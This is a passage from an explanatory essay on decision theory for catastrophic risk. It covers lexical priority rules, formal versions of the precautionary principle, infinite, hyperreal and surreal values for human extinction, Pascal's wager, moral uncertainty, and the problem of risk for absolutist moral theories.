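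In their example, an agent has four steps to move around a small map, and some moves carry a 10% chance of an unsafe outcome. The agent passes up a large reward when another direction is safer, but goes for the reward when both directions are equally dangerous. They concede that lexical objectives are appropriate only when people cannot trade one goal against another, which may be uncommon in practice.

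### A formal precautionary principle

The best-known philosophical use of the rule is as a version of the *precautionary principle*. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, the United Nations adopted a formulation under which governments should not postpone cost-effective measures merely because the science is uncertain, when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Stefánsson points out that this formulation is far from a rule for choosing between options.

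The philosopher Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that any attempt to turn the principle into such a rule would be incoherent. Under one of his versions, we should reject an option if it is more likely than another to cause a catastrophe, and two options are equally good if they are equally likely to cause one. This version would rank two flood barriers equally if they had the same chance of failing catastrophically, even if one was more likely to let water into a few cellars. But it seems obvious that, other things being equal, we should prefer the option that makes a bad outcome less likely, so we should choose the barrier that is less likely to let water into the cellars.

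Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, shows that this contradiction arises even without precise probabilities and even if some outcomes can't be compared. Some defenders of the principle had hoped to avoid the contradiction by dropping those assumptions, because they think the principle matters most when we know very little. But Stewart also notes that a defender might reject the part about equally likely catastrophes. The lexical rule does this by using the ordinary score to choose between the barriers.

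Another argument that the rule is incoherent still applies after that change. It assumes that better odds among ordinary outcomes can make up for a small enough increase in the chance of catastrophe. Stefánsson argues that a precautionary rule must then either violate transitivity or give conflicting advice about actions judged one at a time and as a set. For instance, a regulator might approve 1,000 chemicals individually, each adding a one-in-a-million chance of ecological collapse, but reject them as a set because the combined risk is about 1 in 1,000.

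In 2021 the philosophers Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches answered these arguments by formulating the precautionary principle as lexical expected utility. They reject the assumption about trade-offs. Under their rule, if a chemical adds any risk of collapse and banning it adds none, the regulator must ban it, even when the chemicals are considered together. Because the rule drops only the continuity axiom, it always ranks options consistently for given probabilities and a given threshold.

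Giving catastrophe absolute priority makes the precautionary principle stricter than most of its supporters want. Stefánsson (2019), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, explains that most of them allow some trade-offs to avoid the charge of absolutism. Bartha and DesRoches acknowledge that their model can have absolutist implications but think these are defensible. They also let decision-makers say what counts as a catastrophe, so someone who thinks nothing does will maximise expected utility.

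Stefánsson finds it very hard to believe that the true ranking of options has this structure, since then no gain in welfare could ever justify any chance of a public health catastrophe. Bartha and DesRoches offer a practical defence, describing two situations in which it can make sense to act as if continuity fails, even if the true ranking satisfies it.

Sometimes the probabilities and utilities are too uncertain to show whether continuity holds or to calculate expected utility. The lexical rule may still give an answer, because applying it often requires knowing only that one option could cause a catastrophe and another could not.

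In other cases, continuity may hold in principle but make no difference within the realistic range of numbers. Suppose that B's chance of extinction is between 1 in a billion and 1 in a million, and that extinction is worse than 10 trillion deaths. Expected utility then ranks B as worse than A throughout the range, just as the lexical rule does, so we don't need to know the exact probability. Steel and Bartha argue similarly that a lexical model may be a good enough approximation, and may lead to better decisions than a model that demands precise probabilities.

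Stefánsson accepts that people who use the rule might do better in practice than people who attempt a cost-benefit analysis. But this defends the rule only as a shortcut, in cases where it agrees with the full calculation. The two would disagree if B's chance of extinction were one in a trillion. B's 10 trillion deaths would then count for only 10 in expectation, but the lexical rule would still prefer a 1% chance of losing a million people, which is 10,000 expected deaths.

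### Dividing resources among several catastrophes

Critics also complain that the precautionary principle doesn't explain how to divide money among several possible catastrophes, or between catastrophes and everything else. In *Trade‐offs and the precautionary principle*, Steel and Bartha (2023) extend the lexical model to answer this and prove which division of resources is best under various assumptions.

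Their version allows several equally bad catastrophes to occur together, and it minimises the expected number of them. If the death of a million people is one catastrophe and extinction counts as 8,000, then A causes 0.01 expected catastrophes and B causes 0.008. A is slightly worse, as it was under the simple product. The lexical rule therefore ranks catastrophes above lesser harms, but how it ranks one catastrophe against another still depends on how we score them.

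Some catastrophes can only happen once. Steel and Bartha call a catastrophe *terminal* if nothing that happens afterwards makes any difference, and human extinction is the clearest example. For terminal catastrophes, the model minimises the probability that one occurs instead of the expected number of catastrophes.

This can change where the money should go. Suppose there are two independent threats, X with a 90% chance of occurring and Y with a 20% chance. The budget can reduce either the chance of X to 85% or the chance of Y to 10%.

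| | Expected number of catastrophes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Spend nothing | 1.10 | 92% |
| Reduce X to 85% | 1.05 | 88% |
| Reduce Y to 10% | 1.00 | 91% |

If society can recover from one catastrophe and suffer another, it should spend the money on Y, where the reduction is larger. If either threat would end humanity, society should spend it on X, because preventing Y achieves little when X will probably kill everyone anyway.

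Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, asked participants to divide a fixed budget among several independent existential risks. Participants gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive. This mistake would matter less if the risks were small. With two independent threats of 1 in 1,000 each, the expected number of catastrophes is 0.002 and the chance of at least one is 0.001999, so minimizing either one would nearly always lead to the same division.

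The division between catastrophes and everything else is more awkward for a lexical rule, because it removes the ordinary economic reason to stop spending at some point. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that society should not necessarily prevent every one of several catastrophes, even if preventing each would pass a cost-benefit test by itself. One reason is that large projects make society poorer, so each additional sacrifice hurts more. Under the lexical rule, society should still spend another dollar as long as it would lower the chance of catastrophe at all.

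Steel and Bartha nevertheless argue that their model can recommend a balance between preventing disasters and other concerns. According to Stefánsson, the model minimises the long-run risk of catastrophe, and a society that ruins itself to prevent one disaster may be less able to prevent the next. Suppose the risk of extinction is 1% a year. Emergency spending could halve it this year, but would leave society so poor that the risk rose to 1.2% in each of the following ten years. The total risk over the 11 years would be 11.8% with the spending and 10.5% without it, so the model recommends against the spending.

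This answers the objection that the rule would require closing every school to build bunkers. But schools still matter under the rule only as a means of survival, so it would require closing them if that made extinction even slightly less likely in the long run.

### More than two tiers

A threshold at a million deaths treats extinction and a disaster that kills a million people as equally bad, while a threshold at extinction treats the million deaths as an ordinary harm. Someone who dislikes both results can add a tier, so that each outcome has separate scores for extinction, other catastrophes and everything else.

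- Option A: (0, −0.01, −10,000)
- Option B: (−0.000001, 0, −8,000)

B is worse because extinction takes priority. If B's disaster instead killed 10,000 people, and the threshold for the middle tier stayed at a million deaths, A would be worse because only A could cause a catastrophe. If neither option could cause extinction or another catastrophe, the one with more expected deaths would be worse.

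Herzberg's *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* (2009) shows how to build any number of tiers from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. He writes about infinitely good outcomes, but the method also works for harms. It begins with ordinary outcomes, for which continuity holds, so the theorem gives each a single utility. He then adds a special outcome, such as a catastrophe, whose slightest probability outweighs any difference among ordinary outcomes. A gamble that includes it gets a new first score for the probability of that outcome, followed by the old score for the rest of the gamble, multiplied by the probability that the special outcome does not occur. Each further special outcome must outweigh all earlier outcomes, including the previous special one, and adds another score in front. Herzberg also shows that a single score can represent the same ranking if we allow infinite numbers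 known as hyperreals.

Steel and Bartha mention that there could be three or more tiers but keep to one level of catastrophe, because the precautionary principle usually refers to only one. Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne (2023), in *Reasonable precaution or unjust discrimination?*, develop the idea for cases in which a precaution may itself be a moral catastrophe. Their main example is the rule that excluded men who have sex with men from giving blood. Tests can miss HIV for about ten days after infection, and the health authorities pointed to the higher rate of HIV in this group. Opponents saw the rule as discrimination based on sexual orientation.

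They imagine several people who agree about the facts but order the harms differently:

| Person | Order of priority | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | Infection, then discrimination, then ordinary costs and benefits | Exclude |
| Bob | Discrimination, then infection, then ordinary costs and benefits | Admit |
| Carmen | Infection and discrimination together, then ordinary costs and benefits | Depends on the chance of infection |
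| Fuyumi | Everything together | Depends on all the costs and benefits |

Carmen has to say how bad the two catastrophes are relative to each other. If she thinks excluding the donors is a tenth as bad as infecting a patient, she will admit them as long as the chance of an infection is below 10%. Fuyumi gives nothing absolute priority, so she maximises ordinary expected utility.

Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne do not say whose order is right. They see the model as a way to get people to ask better questions, such as whether two harms are comparable and, if not, which should come first. This is useful when people on different sides of an argument both appeal to catastrophes. The model also shows that Bob is as much an absolutist as Anna.

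But the example also shows that a tier can easily require more than its supporter intended. Every donor has some chance of carrying an undetected infection. If preventing infections comes before everything else, Anna should turn away all donors, which would also avoid discrimination. She can avoid this conclusion by counting deaths from a shortage of blood as catastrophes too, but then she must weigh those deaths against infections, as Carmen weighs infections against discrimination.

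The same problem arises in military strategy, one of the applications Herzberg suggests. He describes commanders who would risk nearly everything to win a war and would risk all their supplies to save soldiers, which puts victory first, soldiers second and supplies third. Taken literally, this ranking would require a commander to sacrifice the whole army for a one-in-a-trillion improvement in the chance of victory. A commander who refuses is willing to trade some chance of victory for lives, and needs to decide at what rate.

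## Infinite and non-standard values for extinction

Someone who believes that nothing could make up for extinction can give it a value of minus infinity and still multiply values by probabilities. Option B then has an expected value of minus infinity, because it has a one-in-a-million chance of extinction. Option A's expected value is still −10,000, so B is worse, as it is under the lexical rule.

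The scheme breaks down when both options could end in extinction:

- 50% chance of extinction: 0.5 × −∞ = −∞
- one-in-a-billion chance: 0.000000001 × −∞ = −∞

Assigning infinite disvalue to extinction makes a one-in-a-billion chance of it as bad as a 50% chance, which is 500 million times as likely. Nearly every policy carries some chance of extinction, so a government using this scheme would have no reason to prefer one such policy to another.

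DesRoches (2020), in *On the Concept and Conservation of Critical Natural Capital*, describes the same problem in ecological economics, where some writers give infinite value to the parts of the environment that people cannot survive without. Suppose the chance of losing the ozone layer is 95% if we do nothing and 1% if we intervene. If the loss is infinitely bad, both choices have an expected value of minus infinity. Assigning infinite value also makes small and large breaches of an environmental limit equally bad. If crossing a limit of 350 parts per million of atmospheric carbon dioxide is infinitely bad, 351 is as bad as 551.

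This crude version violates not only the continuity axiom but also independence in its usual form, which requires a strict preference between two gambles to stay strict when we mix both with the same third gamble. Losing nobody is better than losing one person. But if we add the same 1% chance of extinction to each, both are worth minus infinity, so neither is better than the other.

### Hájek's objection to Pascal's wager

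The same arithmetic undermines the best-known argument from infinite value. In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued that we should live as believers because believers gain an infinite reward if God exists, and everything else at stake is finite. Wagering for God then has infinite expected value, however small the probability that God exists.

In 2003 Alan Hájek developed an objection to Pascal's wager that others had raised before him. Someone could toss a coin and live as a believer only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is still infinity, so the coin toss has the same expected value as wagering for God outright. Bartha (2007) explains in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value* that even people who do their best to avoid belief have some chance of ending up as believers, so their strategy also has infinite expected value and Pascal's premises give nobody a reason to wager for God.

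The objection also applies to extinction. Suppose a government bans an experiment that might destroy the world. If there is any chance that somebody will run it illegally, banning the experiment and running it in a state laboratory both have an expected value of minus infinity.

The philosopher George Schlesinger responds by adding a tie-breaker. If two acts offer different chances of the same prize, he says we should choose the act with the higher chance. For extinction, this means choosing the lower risk. That is obviously the right answer, but Bartha notes the tie-breaker looks ad hoc unless it follows from a general theory of preferences.

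### The ruin argument

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, argue that some harms really are infinite. They define ruin as a loss from which there is no recovery, such as a species going extinct or a gambler losing their whole fortune. They measure harm by adding up the destruction over all the time it lasts. Extinction lasts forever, so its harm is infinite, and any chance of it outweighs any possible gain, which they take to be finite. They conclude that cost-benefit analysis does not apply to such risks, and that anyone proposing an action that might cause global ruin must instead show with near-certainty that it is safe. They would therefore severely restrict genetically modified crops, but they regard the harm from nuclear energy as comparatively limited.

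If a loss is infinitely bad because it lasts forever, a permanent benefit, such as the eradication of smallpox, should be infinitely good. Counting only the time humanity would otherwise have survived would avoid this, but it would also make the harm of extinction finite, because humanity must end some day.

The standard of near-certainty doesn't fit the argument either. An action that is 99.9999% certain to be safe still has an infinite expected harm if the remaining possibility is infinitely bad. Taleb and colleagues also say that we can treat the probability of some natural risks as practically zero because the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations, but an infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite.

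Their better point is that destroying everything is more than ten times as bad as destroying a tenth of it, because the future is lost as well. This is close to Parfit's argument about the last 1% of humanity, and a large but finite penalty for extinction is enough to account for it.

Another part of their case doesn't need infinite values at all. If an action carries a probability p of ruin each time, the chance of ruin after n repetitions is:

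1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1 in 10,000, the chance grows as follows:

- 1,000 repetitions: 9.5%
- 10,000 repetitions: 63%
- 50,000 repetitions: 99.3%

Someone who dismisses each risk as negligible may therefore follow a policy that is almost certain to end in ruin. That is a good reason to judge the policy as a whole, but it doesn't support the claim by Taleb and colleagues that we must treat any genuine risk of ruin "as if it were inevitable". For example, if each repetition is half as risky as the one before, starting from 1 in 10,000, the total chance of ruin never reaches 1 in 5,000.

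Ordinary expected value already accounts for repetition. Suppose each repetition brings a benefit b and a probability p of ruin, which is a fixed loss V. People who continue until ruin will manage about 1/p repetitions on average and gain about b/p in total. This is more than V if b is more than pV, which is also the condition for a single repetition to be worthwhile.

### Reasons to think extinction is finitely bad

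Colyvan, Justus and Regan (2010) sympathise with people who want strong protection for nature but argue that assigning it infinite value is the wrong way to get it. They think people often confuse intrinsic, infinite and incommensurable value. Something has intrinsic value if its value doesn't depend on anyone valuing it or finding it useful, however large or small that value is. A human life may matter for its own sake, but two lives matter more than one. Infinite value is on the same scale as other values and exceeds them all, whereas incommensurable value can't be placed on that scale. Someone who feels that humanity is priceless could have any of the three in mind.

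Even a very large future has a finite total value. Pettigrew's long and happy future, described earlier, is worth 10¹⁹ years of happy life. If extinction would destroy all of it, an extra 1 in 10²¹ chance of extinction reduces the expected total by 0.01 years of happy life, or about four days. A society that gave extinction infinite weight would sacrifice any number of present lives to remove that chance.

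The future might be infinite. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, points out that if we simply add up welfare, a world with infinitely many happy beings is infinitely valuable. Someone who gives any ordinary probability to humanity having such a future must accept that the expected loss from extinction is infinite, even though each life has a finite value, and so needs a way to compare infinite losses.

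### Hyperreal numbers

One solution is to replace ∞ with a number that obeys the usual rules of arithmetic. The hyperreal numbers, which the mathematician Abraham Robinson developed in the 1960s, include all the real numbers, infinite numbers larger than every real number, and *infinitesimals*, which are closer to zero than any nonzero real number. If w is an infinite hyperreal, half of w is smaller than w, w + 1 is larger than w, and w − w is 0.

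If extinction scores −w, the two risks that minus infinity could not separate become:

- 50% chance of extinction: −0.5w
- one-in-a-billion chance: −0.000000001w

The 50% chance is now 500 million times as bad, as it should be.

Herzberg (2011), in *Hyperreal Expected Utilities and Pascal's Wager*, proves a version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem for hyperreal utilities. This version keeps completeness, transitivity and independence but weakens continuity, so the highest chance of extinction worth taking to save one life may be infinitesimal.

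For ordinary probabilities, this scheme ranks options exactly as the lexical rule does. The expected value of any option is −qw + e, where q is its chance of extinction and e is the expected value of everything else. If two options differ in q by any real amount, however small, that difference multiplied by w is infinite, and no finite difference in e can make up for it. If they have the same q, the option with the higher e ranks higher.

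We can reproduce a lexical rule with a middle tier by scoring extinction at −w² and the death of a million people at −w, where w is an infinite number. Extinction is then worse, because w² is infinitely larger than w.

The hyperreal scheme and the lexical rule can rank options differently when probabilities can be infinitesimal. Suppose an option's only risk is an 8,000/w chance of extinction. On the hyperreal scheme, its expected value is −8,000, so it is slightly better than A. The lexical rule would still prefer A, which has no chance of extinction. The hyperreal scheme also implies that it is worth accepting a chance of extinction below about 1/w to save one life. It therefore sets a rate of exchange between extinction and ordinary harms, but nobody who uses only ordinary probabilities could apply it.

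Chen and Rubio (2020), in *Surreal Decisions*, use an example to explain what an infinitesimal probability could mean. Rene can have a free ticket in a fair lottery with infinitely many tickets, one of which pays $10. She would rather have the ticket than not, but she wouldn't pay any money for it. Her probability of winning must therefore be above zero but below every positive real number.

It is harder to see how anyone could reach an infinitesimal probability for an actual hazard. In another of their examples, Blaise has a ticket to salvation and won't sell it at any price until he receives enough evidence against it to accept a finite sum. But if a hypothesis starts with a positive real probability, evidence that makes it a thousand times less likely leaves it with one, and so do a million such pieces of evidence. Unless the evidence is infinitely strong, Blaise must have started with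 an infinitesimal probability. A scientist who begins with a one-in-a-million estimate for B can't reach an infinitesimal one through ordinary research, so for most practical purposes the hyperreal scheme is equivalent to the lexical rule.

### Surreal numbers and infinite stakes on both sides

Chen and Rubio prefer the surreal numbers, which the mathematician John Conway discovered. Each surreal number is defined by two sets of earlier numbers and lies above everything in the first set and below everything in the second. If both sets are empty, the number is 0. With only 0 below and nothing above, the number is 1. With 0 below and 1 above, it is ½. With 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on below and nothing above, it is ω, which is infinite. With 0 below and 1, ½, ¼ and so on above, it is the infinitesimal 1/ω.

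These numbers restore independence. Suppose three bets on a fair coin all pay an infinite prize on heads, and on tails pay 10,000, nothing and −10,000 respectively. If the prize is ∞, all three have the same expected value, but if it is ω, they are worth 0.5ω + 5,000, 0.5ω and 0.5ω − 5,000, which ranks them as any sensible person would.

Non-standard values such as ω also give an expected value to a gamble between an infinite gain and an infinite loss. With ∞, the expected value is undefined because ∞ − ∞ has no value. If the gain is ω and the loss is −ω, a gamble with a 90% chance of the gain and a 10% chance of the loss has an expected value of 0.9ω − 0.1ω = 0.8ω.

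Herzberg wrote that he could not see how to prove a version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem for surreal utilities. Chen and Rubio prove one, but consider only decisions with finitely many possible states of the world. They leave infinite sums of surreal numbers to later work, so their theory does not yet cover gambles like the Pasadena game, which has infinitely many outcomes.

They also argue that a very large finite value can't always replace an infinite one. In their example, Theresa gives a probability of 0.6 to the god Odin and 0.4 to his rival Ra, both of whom promise their followers salvation. She follows Odin, and no amount of money would persuade her to switch. If salvation had a finite value n, she would lose 0.2n in expectation by switching, and enough money would make up for that unless she valued each extra dollar so much less than the last that even infinite wealth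 was worth less than 0.2n to her. But if she would still refuse when the two probabilities differed by only 1/n, all the money in the world must be worth less than one unit to her, which is hard to believe.

The same reasoning applies to someone who would never accept a higher extinction risk for any benefit. A finite penalty for extinction would imply that they see almost no value in anything else. Infinite values describe this person's preferences better, but that doesn't make the preferences reasonable. Chen and Rubio acknowledge that their theory cannot describe someone who refuses every trade, because the trade would always be worth taking if the difference in probability were a small enough infinitesimal.

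Weighing infinite stakes on both sides remains difficult even when the expected values can be calculated. The classic case is the "many gods" objection to Pascal. In Chen and Rubio's version, Zeus rewards his followers and damns everyone else, Athena rewards everyone, and Apollo rewards atheists and damns everyone else. With probabilities of 0.5 for Zeus, 0.3 for Athena and 0.1 for Apollo, following Zeus is worth 0.7ω + 10 and atheism is worth −0.1ω + 10. If the probabilities are instead 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, atheism is better. Pascal's argument was meant to hold whatever the evidence for God, but here the better choice depends on the evidence for each god.

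The best choice depends even more on the size of the infinities. If Apollo's reward is infinitely greater than anything Zeus can offer or threaten, a 10% chance that Apollo exists makes atheism the best choice, even though Zeus is five times as likely to exist. Following Zeus becomes best again only if the probability that Apollo exists is infinitesimal.

Precautions against extinction can raise the same problem. Suppose a world government would cut the chance of extinction from 2% to 1% but would carry a 3% chance of permanent tyranny. If extinction scores −w, the result depends on the score for tyranny:

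| Score for permanent tyranny | Without world government | With world government | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1w | −0.02w | −0.013w | World government |
| −0.5w | −0.02w | −0.025w | No world government |
| −w² | −0.02w | −0.01w − 0.03w² | No world government, however small the chance of tyranny |

The number system allows all three scores and gives no reason to choose one over another. Anyone who assigns extinction an infinite value must therefore still decide how bad it is compared with every other infinite harm.

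### Relative utilities

Bartha avoids infinite numbers almost entirely by working with ratios. He measures how good an outcome X is relative to another outcome Y, starting from a base-point Z that is no better than either. For ordinary preferences, the relative utility is:

(u(X) − u(Z)) ÷ (u(Y) − u(Z))

When preferences violate continuity, no single real-valued utility function u can represent them, so he defines the ratio directly from choices between gambles. X is infinitely better than Y, relative to Z, if any chance of X, however small, with Z otherwise, is at least as good as Y for certain.

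His rule is to maximise expected utility relative to the best possible outcome. When one outcome is infinitely bad, such as damnation, he uses it as the base-point. If we do the same with extinction, it gets a relative utility of 0, and a world with no deaths gets 1. The loss of a million people also gets 1, for someone who would not accept any chance of extinction to prevent it. The results are:

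- Option A: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1 = 1
- Option B: 0.999999 × 1 + 0.000001 × 0 = 0.999999
- 50% chance of extinction: 0.5
- one-in-a-billion chance of extinction: 0.999999999

This calculation uses only finite numbers and gives the same ranking as the lexical rule. That rule follows from the usual axioms other than continuity, so it also supplies the general theory that Schlesinger's tie-breaker lacked.

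Its drawback is that options with the same chance of extinction tie, even if one would kill a million people and the other nobody. To rank them, we have to choose another base-point. DesRoches, who had already applied Bartha's method to the environment in joint work with him, uses the ozone layer as an example. If the base-point is worse than total destruction, saving half the layer counts the same as saving all of it. If the base-point is saving a quarter, saving half has a relative utility between 0 and 1, so saving all of it is better.

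Comparing the risk of catastrophe first, then changing the base-point to break ties, is the lexical procedure in two steps, as Hausner's theorem leads us to expect.

Relative utilities add some freedom about how many tiers there should be, so a larger infinity doesn't automatically take priority over a smaller one. Bartha imagines two gods, Argle and Bargle. Argle offers an endless life of finite happiness, and Bargle offers an endless life in which every moment is infinitely happy. A lexical rule with a separate tier for each reward favours Bargle, however unlikely he is to exist. Bartha thinks it more reasonable for someone who would otherwise have an ordinary life to refuse to gamble away Argle's reward for a chance of Bargle's. On that view, the two rewards have a relative utility of 1, and the person should choose whichever god is more likely to exist. An angel who is already immortal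 might reasonably choose differently.

### Whether the infinite number is arbitrary

Hájek and Bartha object that any particular infinite number is an arbitrary choice, since it is unclear why extinction should score −w rather than −2w or −w². Herzberg replies that ordinary utilities are arbitrary in the same way, because their unit and zero point are set by convention.

This reply only partly succeeds. Changing the unit multiplies every score by the same amount, so it can't explain why extinction should score −w instead of −2w when one death scores −1 in both cases. But as long as extinction is the only infinite harm and every probability is a real number, any infinite negative score for extinction produces the same ranking. The choice matters when probabilities are infinitesimal. If extinction scores −w, an 8,000/w chance of it is worth −8,000, which is better than A. If extinction scores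 −2w, the same chance is worth −16,000, which is worse than A. The choice also matters when there is more than one infinite harm, as in the example of tyranny.

Hájek also objected that salvation in Pascal's wager is supposed to be the best thing possible, but if it is worth w, then w + 1 would be better. Herzberg answers that even a saved person would be better off if the people they love were saved too. For extinction, it is an advantage that a worse value is always available, because a painless extinction is surely less bad than one that follows a year of famine. We can represent that difference by giving the two outcomes different hyperreal scores, but not by scoring both as minus infinity.

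### Infinite values under moral uncertainty

Someone who thinks extinction is only finitely bad may still be unsure. Under a theory called *maximising expected choiceworthiness*, we should treat moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty, by averaging an option's scores under different moral theories, weighted by the probability that each theory is true. Baker illustrates this with a person who gives a probability of 1/3 to Kant's ethics and 2/3 to utilitarianism, and who could tell a lie to avoid slight awkwardness. Telling the truth scores 10 under Kant's ethics and 1 under utilitarianism, while lying scores −100 and 2. The weighted averages are 4 for the truth and −32 for the lie, so this person should tell the truth, even though they think lying is probably right.

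Suppose a person is almost certain that extinction is as bad as 8 billion deaths but gives a one-in-a-million probability to the view that it is infinitely bad. Option B then has an expected value of about −8,000 − 0.000000000001w, which is infinitely worse than A. The person must therefore choose between A and B as if they were certain that extinction is infinitely bad, a view they almost entirely reject.

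The result could just as easily go the other way. If the same person gives a two-in-a-million probability to the view that extinction would be infinitely good, because it would end all human wrongdoing, B becomes infinitely better than A. Their ranking of A and B then depends only on how they compare two views they consider wildly implausible, and not on whether a million or 8 billion people die.

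If ∞ replaced w, the theory would give no answer, because every option would have some chance of being infinitely right and some of being infinitely wrong. Baker accepts that surreal numbers remove this paralysis but argues that infinite stakes still dominate, since any real fraction of ω is larger than every finite number. Lexical scores have the same problem with domination.

Some decision theorists try to avoid this problem by arguing that a rational person's utility must have an upper and a lower limit. Baker replies that this doesn't help someone who is uncertain about morality, because a theory that adds up everyone's welfare has no such limit, and anyone who gives that theory any probability must include it in the calculation. Such a person could give every theory with infinite stakes an infinitesimal probability, but they would need a better reason than wanting to avoid the result.

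The argument assumes that different moral theories share a scale, so that −w in one theory is infinitely worse than −8,000 in another. Defenders of the approach have proposed rescaling each theory statistically before combining them, which would prevent any theory from dominating merely because its numbers are larger. Baker objects that the combined theory would then stop responding properly to how much is at stake, and the stakes were the reason for telling the truth in the example about lying.

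## Why any probability of catastrophe takes over, and proposed repairs

Catastrophic stakes can dominate a decision even for someone with no doubts about ethics. Under the lexical rule, ordinary harms and benefits matter only when two options carry exactly the same probability of catastrophe, and real options almost never do. Suppose a health ministry must choose between two malaria programmes. The first would save 100,000 more lives. The second involves slightly less travel, so the chance that somebody spreads a pathogen that kills everyone is lower by one in a quadrillion. If preventing extinction has absolute priority, the ministry must choose the second.

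Critics call this the problem of risk. Martin Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, gives an example. Suppose one death is worse than any number of headaches. A friend has a headache, and driving to the pharmacy for painkillers has a 1 in 10 million chance of killing somebody. Under this rule, the driver must stay at home, even if the painkillers would relieve a million headaches. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, quotes the philosopher Shelly Kagan as saying that people with such a rule would have to "stay huddled in the corner, not daring to move". Someone who gives priority to preventing extinction can't even be sure that doing nothing is the safest option.

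### Three answers to uncertainty

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers a moral theory that absolutely forbids some kind of act. If an act has a probability p of being of that kind, the theory can treat it in three ways:

- *Zero tolerance.* Forbid the act whenever p is above 0.
- *Maximal tolerance.* Forbid it only when p is 1.
- *A limit.* Forbid it when p is above some value in between, and otherwise let a large enough benefit justify it.

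The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person. If this rule forbade punishing anyone who might be innocent, no court could convict, because some chance of innocence always remains. The rule would almost never apply if it required certainty that the person was innocent, since courts rarely have that either. An absolute ban on causing extinction would also almost never apply if it required certainty, because hardly any act is certain to cause extinction.

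Huemer finds the same difficulty in Parfit's view that no quantity of lesser goods could make up for losing Mozart's music. Almost anyone has a tiny chance of producing a masterpiece if somebody pays for their training. Under zero tolerance, all charitable money should therefore go to art rather than to people whose lives are barely worth living.

Frank Jackson and Michael Smith had raised the problem four years earlier in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). They imagine a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save the ten is to shoot the skier, and nobody knows whether the skier is doing it on purpose. Jackson and Smith assume that an absolutist may shoot a deliberate killer but not someone who threatens others by accident. One possible response, which *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith*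 (2008) calls the threshold view, permits the shot if the probability that the skier is innocent is low enough. Huemer notes that many absolutists would allow the shot whether or not the skier is acting deliberately, so he prefers the example of the courts.

Some absolutists try to avoid this problem by forbidding only intended harm, since people usually know what they intend. Jackson and Smith reply that nobody can be certain of their own intentions. Huemer thinks a more serious problem is that people can intentionally harm someone who may or may not be innocent. A pilot who bombs a city to frighten the enemy into surrender could argue that the plan would work just as well if everybody there were a soldier. An absolutist who rejects this excuse must say how probable the victims' innocence has to be before the ban applies, and is left with the same three answers as before. A ban on intended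 harm would also miss most of the danger of extinction. It would cover a weapon built to kill everyone but not a laboratory accident.

### Why a probability limit fails for combined acts

A limit looks like the obvious compromise. But suppose the limit is 1%, and two independent acts each carry a 0.9% risk of catastrophe. Each is permissible by itself. The chance of at least one catastrophe if someone does both is:

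1 − 0.991² = 1.79%

The limit therefore permits each act on its own but forbids doing both, which is called the *agglomeration problem*. It would arise in Jackson and Smith's example if two skiers were on different slopes, each with a 0.9% chance of being innocent.

Huemer argues that this violates a principle he calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". If it is right to do one thing whether or not you do another, and right to do the other whether or not you do the first, then it is right to do both. The "whether or not" condition excludes cases where doing one thing makes the other wrong. For example, a bomb may be safe if someone cuts either the red wire or the blue wire but explode if they cut both. Cutting the red wire is then right only if the blue wire is uncut, so the principle does not apply.

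The same conflict can occur in reverse. Someone with $20,000 can support two struggling artists or help poor people. Each artist needs $10,000 and has slightly less than the threshold chance of producing a masterpiece. Each gift to an artist is a mistake when judged separately, but the two gifts judged together are better than any amount of help for the poor.

A defender of the limit can answer that acts which share a risk are not independent, so a second act becomes wrong once the first has used up most of the permitted risk. Huemer tests this on a policy of convicting defendants only when the chance of innocence is below a thousandth of the limit. With a limit of 1%, that is 1 in 100,000. The policy still breaks the limit after about 1,000 convictions, and after a million it is almost certain to have punished somebody innocent. The standard of proof would depend on who is on the jury if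 each juror counts only their own past verdicts, and would rise towards certainty with every trial if everyone counts all verdicts.

Adding up everyone's risks makes more sense for extinction, because all of humanity shares the result. But the specialists mentioned earlier put the risk of extinction this century at 6%. If the limit is 1%, we have passed it, and every further risk is forbidden, as under zero tolerance. If the limit is above 6%, whoever acts first can use up the remaining allowance and leave none for anyone else.

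Another answer is to limit the risk to each person instead of the total risk. Courts could then punish an occasional innocent person, provided that no particular defendant faced too high a chance of it. Huemer objects with three ways to end a war, each of which would save many more lives than it cost. The limit is 10%:

| Tactic | Innocent people killed | Highest risk to any innocent person | Verdict |
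|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot the enemy leader's brother | 10.1% chance of one | 10.1% | Forbidden |
| Bomb a building | 10% chance of 500 | 10% | Permitted |
| Destroy one of ten cities at random | 1 million for certain | 10% | Permitted |

A soldier who must choose between the first tactic and the third would have to destroy a city. This version of the limit is useless for extinction anyway, because extinction kills everybody, which makes each person's risk the same as the total risk. Two acts that each carry a 0.9% risk of extinction together expose everyone to a 1.79% risk.

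### Lee-Stronach's relative threshold

Lee-Stronach (2017), in *Moral priorities under risk*, keeps the lexical rule but has decision-makers ignore any risk whose probability falls below a de minimis threshold. Lee-Stronach's dissertation, *Morality Under Risk* (2018), develops the same argument and gives the example of an official who sets a speed limit and puts public safety before passengers' satisfaction. Raising the limit would make pedestrians much more careful, but an accident would be worse.

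| Option | Chance that pedestrians are careless | Safety score if they are | Expected safety | Expected satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the limit | 0.1% | −1,000 | −1 | 1 |
| Keep the limit | 45% | −2 | −0.9 | −1 |

The lexical rule requires the official to keep the limit. If the official ignores the 0.1% chance, raising the limit gets a safety score of 0 and becomes the better choice.

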